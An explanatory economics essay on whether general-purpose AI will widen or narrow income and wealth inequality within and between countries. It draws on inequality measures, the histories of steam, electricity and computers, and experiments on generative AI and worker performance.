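# Will general-purpose AI widen or narrow inequality within and between countries?

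## What would it mean for AI to widen or narrow inequality?

Economic inequality is the unevenness of income and wealth among people or among countries. Artificial intelligence (AI) could change it by raising what some people produce and earn, by replacing others, and by enriching those who own the technology. Economists disagree about the net result, partly because these effects can offset each other and partly because "inequality" covers several quantities that need not move together. US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026) described two futures in his speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*. In one, AI works as a cheap tutor and assistant and helps lower-paid workers most. In the other, it removes lower- and middle-income jobs and increases the wealth of people at the top. He declined to predict either.

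### Wages, income, wealth and national averages

Wages are what people receive for their work. Total income also includes income from assets, such as dividends, interest and rent, and official statistics usually count cash from the government too. Wealth is the value of everything a household owns, minus its debts. A country's average income is its national income divided by its population, so it doesn't measure how income is distributed within the country.

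In the United States, the highest-earning fifth of households received 52% of all income in 2024 and the bottom fifth received 3%, according to Barr. Wealth is more unequal. The bottom half of households holds less than 3% of it, and the top 0.1% holds 15%. Barr's figure for the top tenth, 59%, looks too low. The top 1% had about $55 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, or 31.7% of the total, according to Bloomberg's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026). The next 9% had another $63 trillion, according to FRED's *Net Worth Held by the 90th to 99th Wealth Percentiles*, a Federal Reserve data series. That puts the top tenth's share at about 68%. Wealth is also more unequal than income worldwide. The top tenth of adults gets 53% of income and owns three-quarters of wealth, while the bottom half gets 8% and owns 2%, according to the World Inequality Lab's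 *Global Economic Inequality*.

These quantities can move in different directions, as an invented economy of two people shows. One person earns a wage of 40. The other earns a wage of 80 and gets another 20 from shares. AI then raises the lower wage by 20%, to 48, and the higher wage by 10%, to 88, while income from the shares doubles to 40. The ratio between the wages narrows from 2.0 to 1.8, so a study of wages alone would find that AI reduced inequality. But the ratio between total incomes widens from 2.5 (100 against 40) to 2.7 (128 against 48). The shares are probably worth a good deal more too, which would widen the wealth gap. Both people are better off, and average income is up by about a quarter.

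### How economists put a number on the gap

The 90-10 ratio is the wage that 10% of workers exceed, divided by the wage that 90% of workers exceed. Statisticians also apply it to household incomes. Rugaber (2026), in *American incomes finally top pre-pandemic levels, fighting against inflation all the way*, an Associated Press report on official US figures, puts the 90th percentile of household income at $261,300 in 2025 and the 10th at just over $20,000, a ratio of a bit more than 13, up from 12.7 the year before. Taxes and tax credits narrow the gap. The Census Bureau's *Post-tax Income Inequality Rose From 2009 to 2024* (2025) puts the ratio after taxes and credits at 9.9 in 2024, up from 8.6 in 2009. Household and wage ratios measure different things, since a household may have two earners or none. Neither ratio reflects changes above the 90th percentile. If AI tripled the income of the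 richest 1% without changing anyone else's, the 90-10 ratio would stay the same.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality across the whole range of incomes. It is the average difference in income between all possible pairs of people, divided by twice the mean income. It is 0 if everyone has the same income and approaches 1 if one person has everything, though many publications multiply it by 100. A Gini of 40 therefore means that two people picked at random differ, on average, by 80% of the mean income. The World Bank considers inequality high when the Gini is above 40, and the Bank's *The geography of high inequality* counts 49 such economies, with about 22% of the world's people. Barr notes that the United States had the sixth-highest Gini in the G20 group of large economies in 2024.

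The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as pay. Most of the rest goes to the owners of capital, such as buildings, machines, software and companies. In the two-person economy, the labour share fell from 86% to 77% even though both wages rose. In practice, a falling labour share widens inequality because capital ownership is so unequal. If every household owned an equal stake in every company, a shift from pay to profits would make incomes more equal.

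### Gaps inside countries and gaps between them

Inequality among all the people in the world has a within-country part, the gaps among people in the same country, and a between-country part, the gaps among countries' average incomes. Economists separate the two parts using the mean log deviation. To calculate it, they divide the world's average income by each person's income, take the natural logarithm of each result, and average the logarithms. The measure is 0 when all incomes are equal and has no upper limit.

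Logarithms make it possible to split inequality into between-country and within-country parts. If someone has an income of 5 in a country where the average is 10, and the world average is 25, then the world average is 5 times their income. That ratio is the product of 2.5 (world average over country average) and 2 (country average over own income). Logarithms turn products into sums, so ln 5 = ln 2.5 + ln 2, or 1.61 = 0.92 + 0.69. Averaged over everyone, the first term gives the between-country part and the second gives the within-country part, with nothing left over. The Gini coefficient usually can't be split into these two parts without a remainder.

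*Global Inequality and Economic Growth* (Garcia Rojas, Yonzan and Lakner, 2025), a World Bank paper, uses this method to estimate world inequality in 2024 at 0.720, of which 0.487 lay between countries and 0.233 within them. Differences between countries therefore made up about two-thirds of the total. The between-country part had fallen from 0.753 in 1990, mostly because of fast growth in populous Asian countries, above all China, while the within-country part had barely changed.

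Suppose there are only two countries, with equal populations and average incomes of 10 and 40, so the world average is 25. The between-country part is the average of ln(25/10) = 0.916 and ln(25/40) = −0.470, which is 0.223. AI then raises average income by 10% in one country and 20% in the other.

| | Poor country | Rich country | Gap in money | Between-country part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 40 | 30 | 0.223 |
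| Poor country gains 10%, rich country 20% | 11 | 48 | 37 | 0.250 |
| Poor country gains 20%, rich country 10% | 12 | 44 | 32 | 0.198 |

Only the difference in growth rates matters here. If both countries had gained 20%, the mean log deviation would have stayed at 0.223. In the last row, inequality falls even though the rich country gained 4 and the poor one only 2. The gap in money grew, so someone who cares about absolute distance could fairly call that a widening. The mean log deviation, the Gini and the 90-10 ratio are relative measures, so all three would fall.

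World inequality could still rise in that last case. The between-country part drops by 0.025, so the total would go up if AI widened the gaps inside the two countries by more than that. The within-country part has risen by about that much before, from 0.244 to 0.270 between 1990 and 2010, according to Garcia Rojas and colleagues. For comparison with the opposite case, in which the rich country gains more, the pandemic raised the actual between-country part by 0.024 in 2020, the largest one-year rise since at least 1990.

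These estimates rest on household surveys, which tend to miss the very rich and understate income from capital. If AI mostly enriches owners, surveys would capture much of the increase poorly, and the estimated within-country part would be too small. Other data already give a different split. Brookings' *The present and future of global inequality*, which uses estimates of spending, projects in its text that the within-country part will pass half of the total by the mid-2030s, although the title of one chart puts it above half already.

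Inequality would also be changing without AI. Garcia Rojas and colleagues project that if countries keep growing as they did in the 2010s, the world Gini will fall only from 61.4 in 2024 to 60.6 in 2050, after falling by about eight points in the three decades before the pandemic. One reason for the slowdown is that China is moving into the richer part of the world distribution, where its further growth adds to inequality instead of reducing it. AI therefore widens inequality if the gaps end up wider than they would have been without it, though no one can observe that alternative.

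### What AI does to work

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Steam power, electricity and computers are the usual examples. In an earlier text, *What will AI mean for the labour market?*, Barr thought it increasingly likely that AI would join them. Most studies of AI and work since 2022 concern generative AI, which produces text, code, images or speech on request. An AI agent carries out a multi-step task itself, whereas a chatbot only answers a person who does the task.

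Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. It does not measure whether the worker gains or loses. For example, AI could change the job of a clerk who settles insurance claims and writes to customers in three ways. If AI writes and sends the letters, economists call it automation, because AI does a task that the worker used to do. If the clerk still writes the letters but needs half the time, it is augmentation. If the software guides its user through the rules so well that someone with no training can settle claims, it is simplification, because the task now requires less skill. Simplification has mixed effects on inequality. It opens the job to people who could not have got it before, but it also brings new competition to those who already had it, which can hold down their pay.

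One tool often does several of these things at once. Barr points out that spreadsheets took over the simpler parts of bookkeeping and made accountants more productive. He expects AI to replace people whose only job was to write basic code, and to let many others without programming training turn their ideas into working software.

Three features may set AI apart from earlier general-purpose technologies. First, it reaches highly paid mental work such as writing, analysis and programming, whereas steam and electricity mainly changed physical labour. Barr notes that better-paid workers are more exposed to AI. Highly educated workers also already use it more: in a Federal Reserve survey, 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, against 10% of those with a high school degree or less. AI could lower high salaries if it mostly replaces these workers, or raise them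 further if it mostly helps them. Second, AI has spread fast, which leaves workers little time to change trades. The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* counts 1.2 billion users within three years, but use is uneven: about two in three people use AI tools in some rich countries, and close to 5% in many poor ones. Third, few firms make the most capable systems. Developing them takes huge amounts of data and computing power, which favours large firms, and AI speeds up the work on its own successors. Barr thinks the resulting lead could be unprecedented, though he also considers a future in which competition turns AI into a cheap commodity.

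### Performance, pay and ownership

AI's effect on a household's income depends first on who performs better with it. In occupations from customer service to programming, several studies have found the largest gains among the weakest or least experienced workers. *AI's Impact on Income Inequality in the US*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, warns that these findings show little about the whole economy because the studies compare people who do the same job. If AI helps junior lawyers more than senior ones and does nothing for cleaners, the gap among lawyers shrinks but the gap between lawyers and cleaners grows.

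A worker who finishes twice as much in a day with AI does not automatically earn twice as much. The employer may keep the gain as profit or pass it on to customers through lower prices. If a tool lets many more people do the work, pay in the trade may even fall while output rises.

Gains from AI that don't go to workers or customers go to the owners of the AI developers, the data centres, and the companies that use AI. Ownership is the most unequal link. The bottom half of US households held 1.1% of company shares and mutual funds in the first quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*. *U.S. income data for 2024*, from the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, notes that the top tenth holds so much of the income-producing assets that its share of income can rise even while other households' wages are rising. GovAI expects automation to strengthen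 this effect as AI becomes able to do more complex tasks reliably and more income moves from pay to capital. Ownership also affects inequality between countries, because firms that rent AI from abroad pay part of their gains in fees, which count as income in the country where the owners live.

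## What did steam, electricity and computers do to inequality?

### Steam and the pause in British wages

Britain industrialised first, and its workers waited decades for much of the benefit. The economic historian Robert Allen named this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the workers' poverty in 1845. In *Engels' pause* (2009), Allen calculated that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. In the worst stretch, from 1800 to 1830, output per worker grew by 0.63% a year and the average real wage didn't grow. From 1840 to 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, by 123% compared with 90%.

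Allen also estimated who received the difference. He subtracted all wages and land rents from national income and treated the remainder as profit. By this estimate, the labour share fell from about 60% in the late 18th century to around half by the middle of the 19th, while the share of capital rose from 20% to over 40%. He argues that the new techniques needed a great deal of capital, which was scarce, so the return on it climbed from about 10% to more than 20%. In his model only property owners save, so their higher profits paid for more machines and buildings. Once investment had caught up with the new techniques, wages rose along with productivity. Other historians blame the pause in wages on bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive through tariffs until 1846. Allen thinks these may have been incidental, because his model reproduces both the pause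 and the recovery without them.

Nicholas Crafts, another economic historian, disputed much of this in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020). He found that Allen's method gives output growth of 39%, not 46%, and that Allen's own cost-of-living index gives wage growth of 18%, not 12%. Using newer national accounts, Crafts estimated that output per worker rose 44% between 1770 and 1840 and wages rose 27%, which still leaves a gap, but a much smaller one. Two other estimates of wage growth between 1780 and 1840 are higher, at 35% and 46.5%, and would leave little or no pause. Crafts saw no good reason to prefer them, and used the more pessimistic wage data to keep his test fair.

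The sharper disagreement is over the labour share, and comes from using different prices. Suppose a weaver earns 10 shillings a week while the price of cloth falls from 1 shilling a yard to half a shilling, and bread costs the same as before. He can't eat any better, but his wage is now worth 20 yards of cloth to his employer instead of 10. The labour share depends on the price of what he makes, because it equals the wage divided by the price of output, divided again by output per worker. British export goods such as cotton cloth were getting cheaper quickly, so output prices fell relative to the cost of living. Allen had to use the cost of living because good annual figures for the price of national output did not yet exist. With the newer figures, Crafts found that the labour share rose slightly, from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, whereas in Allen's data it was 44% by then. Profits rose from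 17% of national income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but mostly at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22% to 8.5%.

Allen had also calculated the labour share in money values, which avoids having to choose which prices to use, and still found that it fell from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. But that calculation relies on older national accounts. The slow growth in workers' living standards looks well supported, though smaller than Allen's figures suggest. The evidence that owners of capital gained at the expense of workers is much weaker.

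Steam can't have caused much of the pause. James Watt patented his engine in 1769, but British steam engines supplied only about 165,000 horsepower in 1830. Crafts estimates that steam added about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830, and 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870. Steam had its largest effect nearly a century after Watt's patent, when wages were rising and British workers shared in the gains.

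Averages also hide what happened to particular trades. Mechanised spinning made yarn cheap, which at first created a boom for handloom weavers. Their number grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, and their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805. Then power looms took over the work. By 1830 pay was back to 75 pence, and by 1850 only 43,000 handloom weavers were left. Farm labourers rioted between 1830 and 1832 against threshing machines that had wiped out their winter earnings. Meanwhile, new kinds of work spread, and lower-middle-class families grew from 8.6% of all families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846, though probably few handloom weavers were among them.

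### The gap between industrial countries and the rest

The record is much clearer between countries, where inequality widened. Britain was roughly four times richer per person than India when the industrial revolution began and ten times richer by the end of the 20th century, according to the World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Historians call this widening the Great Divergence. UNDP, however, describes the world of 1800 as having "almost no income gap" between regions. The two accounts conflict partly because of the choice of countries, as Allen notes that wages in Britain and the Low Countries were already the highest in Eurasia. But broader averages show a gap too. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) puts average income in Western countries (a group that includes Japan) at 1.9 times the average elsewhere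 in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000.

The rise from four to ten covers two centuries, so it includes the effects of steam, electricity and computers, as well as nearly two centuries of British rule in India. Still, the timing suggests that one technology can affect inequality within and between countries differently. British wages caught up with output after 1840, while the gap between Britain and the countries that had not industrialised kept growing.

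### Electricity and the race with schooling

As electricity spread through American factories and homes in the first half of the 20th century, the gap between high and low wages narrowed. The best-known explanation is in *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008), by the economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz. New technology raises the relative pay of educated workers by increasing demand for them, while schooling lowers it by increasing their supply. In Barr's summary of their history, rapid growth in high-school completion helped the United States move away from farming, and higher education expanded in the second half of the century as more occupations needed specialists.

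The same technology can narrow or widen the pay gap between educated workers and others, depending on how fast schools increase the supply of educated workers. In a simple model, the yearly growth in educated workers' relative pay equals the growth in relative demand for them minus the growth in their relative supply, all divided by a number that measures how easily employers can swap one kind of worker for the other. Suppose that number is 1.5 and technology raises relative demand by 3% a year. If schools raise relative supply by 4.5% a year, the pay advantage of educated workers shrinks by 1% a year. If supply grows by only 1.5%, the advantage grows by 1% a year.

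The equation shows how wage gaps could narrow during a period of fast technical change. It doesn't show that electricity narrowed them, or that schooling did so alone. The growth of trade unions in the same decades and government wage controls during the Second World War also narrowed pay gaps.

### Computers and the middle of the pay scale

US wage gaps began to widen again around 1980. Economists first attributed this to skill-biased technological change, in which computers kept raising demand for educated workers and the supply of graduates no longer kept up. *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) points out that in the standard model of such change, making educated workers more productive always raises the real wages of less educated workers too, even as it widens the gap. But the real wages of less educated Americans stagnated or fell.

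A second explanation is based on the tasks workers do rather than their education. Computers carry out step-by-step instructions, so they could take over bookkeeping, filing and repetitive assembly, but they could not deal with unfamiliar problems, win over a client or clean a hotel room. Much of the work they could do was in the middle of the pay scale, so employment moved out of factory and clerical jobs, partly into better-paid managerial, professional and technical work and partly into lower-paid services. This explains falling real wages better than the race between education and technology does, because workers who lose tasks to a machine have to compete for other jobs, while workers whose colleagues become more productive do not.

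Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, attributed between 50% and 70% of the changes in the US wage structure over four decades to automation. They identified the groups of workers who specialised in routine tasks in industries that automated quickly, and measured how far those groups' wages fell relative to those of other workers.

Acemoglu and colleagues extended the method in 2025. They sorted US workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and whether they were born in the US, and followed each group's wages from 1980 to 2016. They then estimated the share of tasks each group lost to automation and the share it gained from new kinds of work. When a group lost 10% of its tasks, its wages fell by 12% relative to other groups and its hours of work per person fell by 8.2%. When a group gained 10% in new tasks, its relative wages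 rose by 8.5% and its hours by 26%. Lost and new tasks together explain 67% to 84% of the differences in wage growth between groups, while measures of skill-biased change explain no more than a few percentage points.

These are large shares, but only of the changes in pay differences between groups. Because the method compares groups with each other, it misses anything that raised or lowered everybody's wages, including the effect of the cheaper goods that automation makes possible. In its simple form, it also leaves out knock-on effects. For example, a machinist who loses his job and becomes a driver holds down the pay of drivers, who lost no tasks themselves. Acemoglu and colleagues use a fuller model to estimate these effects. The method also doesn't cover pay differences among people in the same group or income from capital, so it can't explain why the incomes of the top 1% grew faster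 than those of other graduates of the same age.

Other rich countries bought the same computers. Acemoglu and colleagues note that jobs shifted between occupations in similar ways across several of them, and that the labour share fell in other industrialised countries as well as in the United States. Changes in wage gaps varied more between countries. In France, which has a high national minimum wage and collective agreements that cover nearly all employees, the ratio between high and low wages hardly changed over decades in which the US ratio climbed. Institutions evidently mattered a good deal, but it is hard to say exactly how much, because countries also differed in how fast they produced graduates, and because employers may hire fewer people where rules hold wages up.

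Institutions could account for more than the 16% to 33% that remains in the US estimate, because all 500 groups lived under the same federal laws. The estimate identifies the workers who lost ground, but it can't show how far they would have fallen with a higher minimum wage or stronger unions.

### Faster arrival, shallower use

A technology can reach a country without being used much there. Comin and Mestieri measured arrival and use separately for 25 technologies, from spinning machines to the internet, in 139 countries over two centuries. For each technology, they drew a curve of how its use grew in each country. If a country's curve has the usual shape but starts later, the country adopted the technology late. They call the delay between invention and arrival the adoption lag. If the curve levels off lower than in Western countries, after allowing for the size of the economy, the country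 uses the technology less intensively.

The lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country has shrunk everywhere, and fastest in poorer countries. Mechanical spindles took an average of 130 years to reach a country, and the internet took 6. But the gap in how intensively countries use new technologies has widened. Averaged over all 25 technologies, intensity of use outside the West was about half the Western level, and it fell by another 0.5% relative to the West for each year later that a technology was invented.

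Comin and Mestieri's model shows why the second trend can outweigh the first. In the model, frontier countries grow by 2% a year, so their income is 2.2 times (1.02^40) that of a country that gets every technology 40 years late. Separately from any delay, a country that uses every technology less has proportionally lower productivity. It also buys fewer machines and materials, so the income gap grows by more than the gap in use. The table applies the model to invented numbers for two eras.

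| | Adoption lag | Use compared with rich countries | Income gap from the lag | Income gap from lower use | Total income gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier era | 40 years | 80% | 2.2 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Later era | 10 years | 40% | 1.2 | 3.7 | 4.5 |

In this example, the lag falls by three-quarters, but the rich country still goes from 3.1 to 4.5 times as rich as the poor one. Using their actual estimates, Comin and Mestieri calculated that the spread of technology widened the income gap between Western and other countries by a factor of 2.9 between 1820 and 2000. The gap actually widened by a factor of 3.9, so their model reproduces about 75% of the increase. Much of the widening came from the late arrival of technology in non-Western countries in the 19th century and from their less intensive use of it in the 20th.

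Low use of technology in poor countries could be a result of the income gap rather than a cause of it, so Comin and Mestieri remove the effect of income before they measure intensity of use. They start by assuming that demand for a technology rises in step with income. When they drop that assumption, relative use still falls, by 0.44% a year instead of 0.50%. They don't try to explain the low use, but they mention possible obstacles, such as a lack of roads for cars, trouble borrowing, and interest groups that use politics to block a technology.

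Mobile phones are a good test because they spread to poor countries faster than almost any earlier technology. In Comin and Mestieri's data, cellphones arrived after an average of 14 years, but their intensity of use was about 48% of the Western level, close to the average for all technologies. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization study, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the method to 31 technologies and found seemingly opposite results. Developing countries used second-generation mobile networks at 110% of the rich-country level, third-generation at 98% and fourth-generation at 135%. The researchers take this as evidence that poorer countries skipped landlines and overtook richer ones.

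The data don't support such a strong conclusion. The figures for these three networks count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. Coverage also can't exceed 100% of the population, so the gap has to shrink as poorer countries approach that limit. Using the older series for cellphones, Fink and colleagues put use in developing countries at about 43% of the rich-country level. Their finding that the gap in use has been closing for technologies invented since 1990 depends entirely on the three coverage series.

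Some poorer countries have nonetheless used phones very intensively. Kenya's M-PESA, which lets people send money by text message from almost any handset, brought financial services to farmers. Menéndez, Fink and Raffo (2026), in *How Intensively Are New Technologies Used?*, observe that gaps in technology use and in economic growth have narrowed together since the 1990s, though they present the link as a question for further research. Inequality between countries has fallen since 1990, while computers and phones were spreading, so the long divergence was not an inevitable result of new technology.

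### How far AI fits the pattern

The gap between having a technology and using it deeply applies most directly to AI. The World Bank reports that one in five small firms it surveyed in six developing economies already uses chatbots, not far below the US share, but mostly for searching, writing and translating. This combination of quick adoption and shallow use widened income gaps in the 20th century.

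The British pause is a weaker precedent for AI. Crafts warns against using the industrial revolution as a template, because productivity grew by less than 0.4% a year in the sixty years after 1770, leaving little extra income to distribute. If AI raises output quickly while replacing many workers, its effects will differ from what happened in Britain around 1800. Britain's population also grew by 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820, about three times its earlier rate. Crafts calculates that growth on that scale would have cut real wages by about a quarter in earlier centuries. Today's rich countries face no such pressure, which is a reason to expect a shorter pause. But the World Bank judges that AI is spreading much faster than steam, electricity or the internet did. Steam spread slowly enough to give most trades a generation or more to adjust, yet the power loom still ruined the handloom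 weavers within about 25 years.

AI also reaches different workers. Office software could only follow rules that someone had written down, so it took over routine work and left judgement to graduates. Generative AI learns from examples, so it competes with people whom computers made better off. Barr worries that it could hurt young graduates, whose skills it copies more easily than earlier technologies could. That would change the race between education and technology. More schooling narrowed pay gaps in the 20th century because employers wanted more educated workers than they could find. If AI reduces that demand, the gap between graduates and other workers may narrow because graduates earn less, and sending more people to university would push graduate pay down further.

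## Do less experienced workers gain the most from AI?

Office computers mostly raised the productivity of educated workers. In most experiments with generative AI, by contrast, the people who were worst at a task improved the most when they used a chat assistant. Economists have found this narrowing of performance gaps, or levelling, in customer service, writing and consulting. In several other experiments, though, the stronger participants gained more, and some weaker ones did worse than they would have without AI.

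### Where weaker workers gained the most

The best-known evidence comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 people who answered technical questions by chat for a large US software company. Most worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small American businesses. Starting in late 2020, the company gave some of these workers a tool built on GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. It read each chat and suggested replies, which the worker could send, edit or ignore. Workers got the tool at different times, so the economists could compare changes in their results with those of colleagues who didn't have it yet. The tool raised the number of problems workers resolved per hour by 15%, from about two.

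Less skilled and less experienced workers resolved about 30% more problems per hour with the AI tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked all the workers by earlier performance and found that the bottom fifth resolved 36% more, while the top fifth resolved no more than before. The best workers also solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Among workers of similar skill, newer ones gained more. With the tool, workers two months into the job did as well as workers without it who had been there for more than six months.

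Managers decided who got the tool first, which would inflate the result if they favoured workers who were about to improve anyway. The estimated gain was no smaller when the economists relied on differences in when each team first got the tool. A later experiment avoids this problem by choosing workers at random. In *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the Chinese online retailer Alibaba gave an AI assistant to about half of 5,940 newer support workers for four weeks in early 2024. The assistant cut the time they took to identify a customer's problem by 7.9% and raised average ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. It had no measurable effect on how many customers came back with the same problem within three days.

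At Alibaba, too, the weaker workers gained the most. But the top fifth got lower ratings, and more of their customers contacted support again. Support workers there handle several chats at once, and when the best ones used the assistant, they left their other chats unattended for longer and answered more slowly. So the gap narrowed partly because the best workers got worse. Everyone in the experiment had been in the job for less than a year, so it doesn't show how the assistant would affect workers with long experience.

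In early 2023, for *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang asked 453 professionals with college degrees, including marketers, consultants and managers, to write two short documents, such as press releases or delicate emails. Half of them could use ChatGPT for the second document. Professionals in the same occupations graded the documents without knowing who had used it. ChatGPT cut the average time by 40%, from 27 minutes to 16, and raised quality by 18%. With ChatGPT, people who had received low grades on the first document improved by one to two points on a seven-point scale, while those who had received high grades kept the same grades. Both groups saved about 10 minutes.

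One measure of the levelling is how well a person's first grade predicts their second. Without ChatGPT, the correlation between the two grades was 0.41, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With ChatGPT, it was 0.14, so a person's own writing ability made much less difference to the result.

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, gave GPT-4, a stronger model, to consultants at Boston Consulting Group, 758 of whom took part. On assignments about developing and selling a new product, those with AI completed 12.2% more of the work, finished it 25.1% faster and improved its quality by about 40%. Quality rose by about 43% for consultants who had performed worse beforehand and 17% for the top half, according to a summary in Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity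 gaps?*

Consultants at one firm resemble each other in education and ability because the firm selected them. Cruces and colleagues tested whether AI also narrows gaps between people with different levels of education. In late 2025 they recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina. The less educated group had finished high school and completed at most part of a degree, while the more educated group had completed more than half of one. Everyone read an email from an imaginary boss about a struggling business, studied a short report with a chart and a table, and wrote a reply that explained the problem and proposed a solution. The researchers randomly gave some of them an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

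Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) higher than the less educated group. If the scores followed a bell curve, a gap that size would put the average person in the more educated group ahead of about 71% of the less educated group. Access to AI raised scores by 1.242 standard deviations in the less educated group and 0.834 in the more educated one, which shrank the gap to 0.139, about a quarter of its original size. On average, less educated people with AI scored much higher than more educated people without it.

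Only 13% of the less educated group and 21% of the more educated group reached the top range with AI, so the gap between them didn't narrow just because the task was so easy that everyone using AI got full marks. A language model graded the answers, but two economics students graded a tenth of them by hand and their scores closely matched the model's. About 13% of the people without the assistant seem to have secretly used AI, so the true effect may be somewhat larger. However, the task needed no knowledge of any particular company or trade, and an experiment of about 20 minutes can't show what would happen over months in a job.

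### What the AI passes on

In the software company, the AI spread the habits of the best workers. Its developers had trained it on past chats, labeled with how long each took and whether the worker solved the problem, and had given extra weight to chats by top performers. Good support workers ask more questions before they offer a solution, which saves time later. They may find it hard to explain when they ask or how they calm an angry customer, but a model can learn such patterns from thousands of examples. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found some evidence that the patterns spread. After the tool arrived, weaker workers changed their writing the most, and their chats became more like those of strong workers, with a similarity score that rose from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale of 0 to 1.

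The gain also depended on how common the problem was. The tool cut the time spent on the most common requests by about 10%. Even new workers know how to handle these, which include password resets. It saved the most time, 14%, on moderately rare problems, which came up often enough for the model to learn from but which any single worker had seldom handled. On the rarest problems, for which it had little training data, it saved 11%. These differences are small, but they fit the idea that AI helps most where it has been trained on more cases than the worker has handled.

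The best workers supplied many of the examples the tool learned from but gained almost nothing from using it, because it mostly showed them what they already did. The company paid hourly wages and bonuses for targets such as chats per hour, so the top performers apparently earned nothing extra for helping to train the model. They followed more of its suggestions over time, even though their chats got slightly worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no decline in the tool's quality during the study, but they worry that the best workers will invent fewer solutions for future models to learn from. They suggest that companies may need to pay people for contributing training data.

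In the writing experiment, the gap between writers narrowed for a simpler reason. Most participants with access to ChatGPT handed in its work with little or no editing. A third said they had submitted its first answer unchanged, and about half said they had edited it, usually for only a few minutes. Those who spent longer editing didn't get better grades, and people who used ChatGPT scored no higher on average than unedited ChatGPT answers that Noy and Zhang had submitted for grading. An employer could wonder what each writer had added, which is one reason why smaller gaps in performance may not lead to smaller gaps in pay.

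The Argentine experiment falls between these two cases. Among people who used the assistant, 64% pasted a complete AI answer into their reply. Both education groups sent about three messages on average and asked for help with about 61% of the task. But the more educated participants gave more detailed instructions about how to think through the problem and more often combined the AI's text with their own. Differences in how people used the assistant were associated with about half of the variation in their scores. This doesn't show that those differences caused the variation, because the people who wrote better instructions probably also understood the problem better.

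### Where stronger people gained more

In *When generative AI increases inequality*, Toni Roldán reports an experiment in which university students took part in a series of one-on-one debates, and a randomly chosen group could prepare with ChatGPT. The more able students gained significantly more from it. He attributes this to the debate format, in which students can't paste in an answer and have to respond to unexpected arguments on the spot, using what they understood while preparing.

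Otis and colleagues gave some small-business owners in Kenya an AI assistant for business advice and found no significant average effect on revenue or profit. Owners who had been doing well improved, while those who had been doing badly got worse. According to Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, the two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice but differed in which advice they chose to follow.

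In *Generative AI And The Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan studied people teaching themselves a technical subject, as stand-ins for knowledge workers early in their careers. Some could use a language model, and others used traditional materials. The model improved results on average. Skill in getting useful answers from the model, filtering them and checking whether they were right predicted who would benefit, while university grades and previous knowledge of the subject did not. People with a lot of this skill gained far more than average, and people with little of it gained hardly anything or did worse. The result undermines the idea that AI simply rewards people who were already ahead, because this skill didn't follow from good grades.

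Cruces and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on programmers. In three field experiments by Cui and colleagues with 4,867 developers, an AI coding assistant raised the number of tasks completed by 26%, with larger gains for less experienced developers. Daniotti and colleagues analyzed more than 160,000 developers and found that the gains were concentrated among the experienced, with little benefit for people early in their careers. The first result comes from experiments and the second from observation of developers at work, so the difference may partly reflect who chose to use AI and for what. But the second covers many more people and a wider range of projects.

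### Why the results differ

AI could narrow or widen the gap between a strong worker and a weak one. To see how it could narrow the gap, suppose the strong worker scores 80 on a task without help and the weak worker scores 50. If AI can write a complete answer worth 75, the weak worker hands it in and scores 75. The strong worker ignores it and still scores 80, so the gap falls from 30 points to 5.

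Now suppose that AI can't do the task and instead gives both workers the same ten suggestions. Four would each raise a worker's score by 4 points, and the other six would each lower it by 4. Each worker follows five. The weak worker can't tell the good ones from the bad and picks at random, so on average follows two good ones and three bad ones and scores 46. The strong worker is a better judge, follows three good ones and two bad ones, and scores 84. The average is still 65, as it was without AI, but the gap has grown from 30 points to 38. The experiment in Kenya had much the same pattern, with no significant average effect and a wider gap between owners.

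The experiments divide fairly neatly according to what people had to do with the AI's output.

| Experiment | What people did with the AI's output | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Sent, edited or ignored suggested replies | Weaker workers |
| Business documents | Handed in a draft, mostly with light edits | Weaker writers |
| Reply to a boss's email | Pasted in all or part of a draft | Less educated people |
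| Small businesses in Kenya | Chose which advice to follow | Owners who were already doing well |
| University debates | Prepared with it, then argued live | More able students |
| Self-study | Questioned and checked the explanations | People skilled at questioning and checking |

Dang and Nguyen use the term "judgement burden" for the expertise a person needs to tell good AI output from bad before using it. This burden explains why advice of uneven quality could help strong students and mislead weak ones. The OECD's *Unlocking productivity with generative AI* (2025), a review of experiments, similarly found that gains depend on the user's expertise and ability to evaluate AI output.

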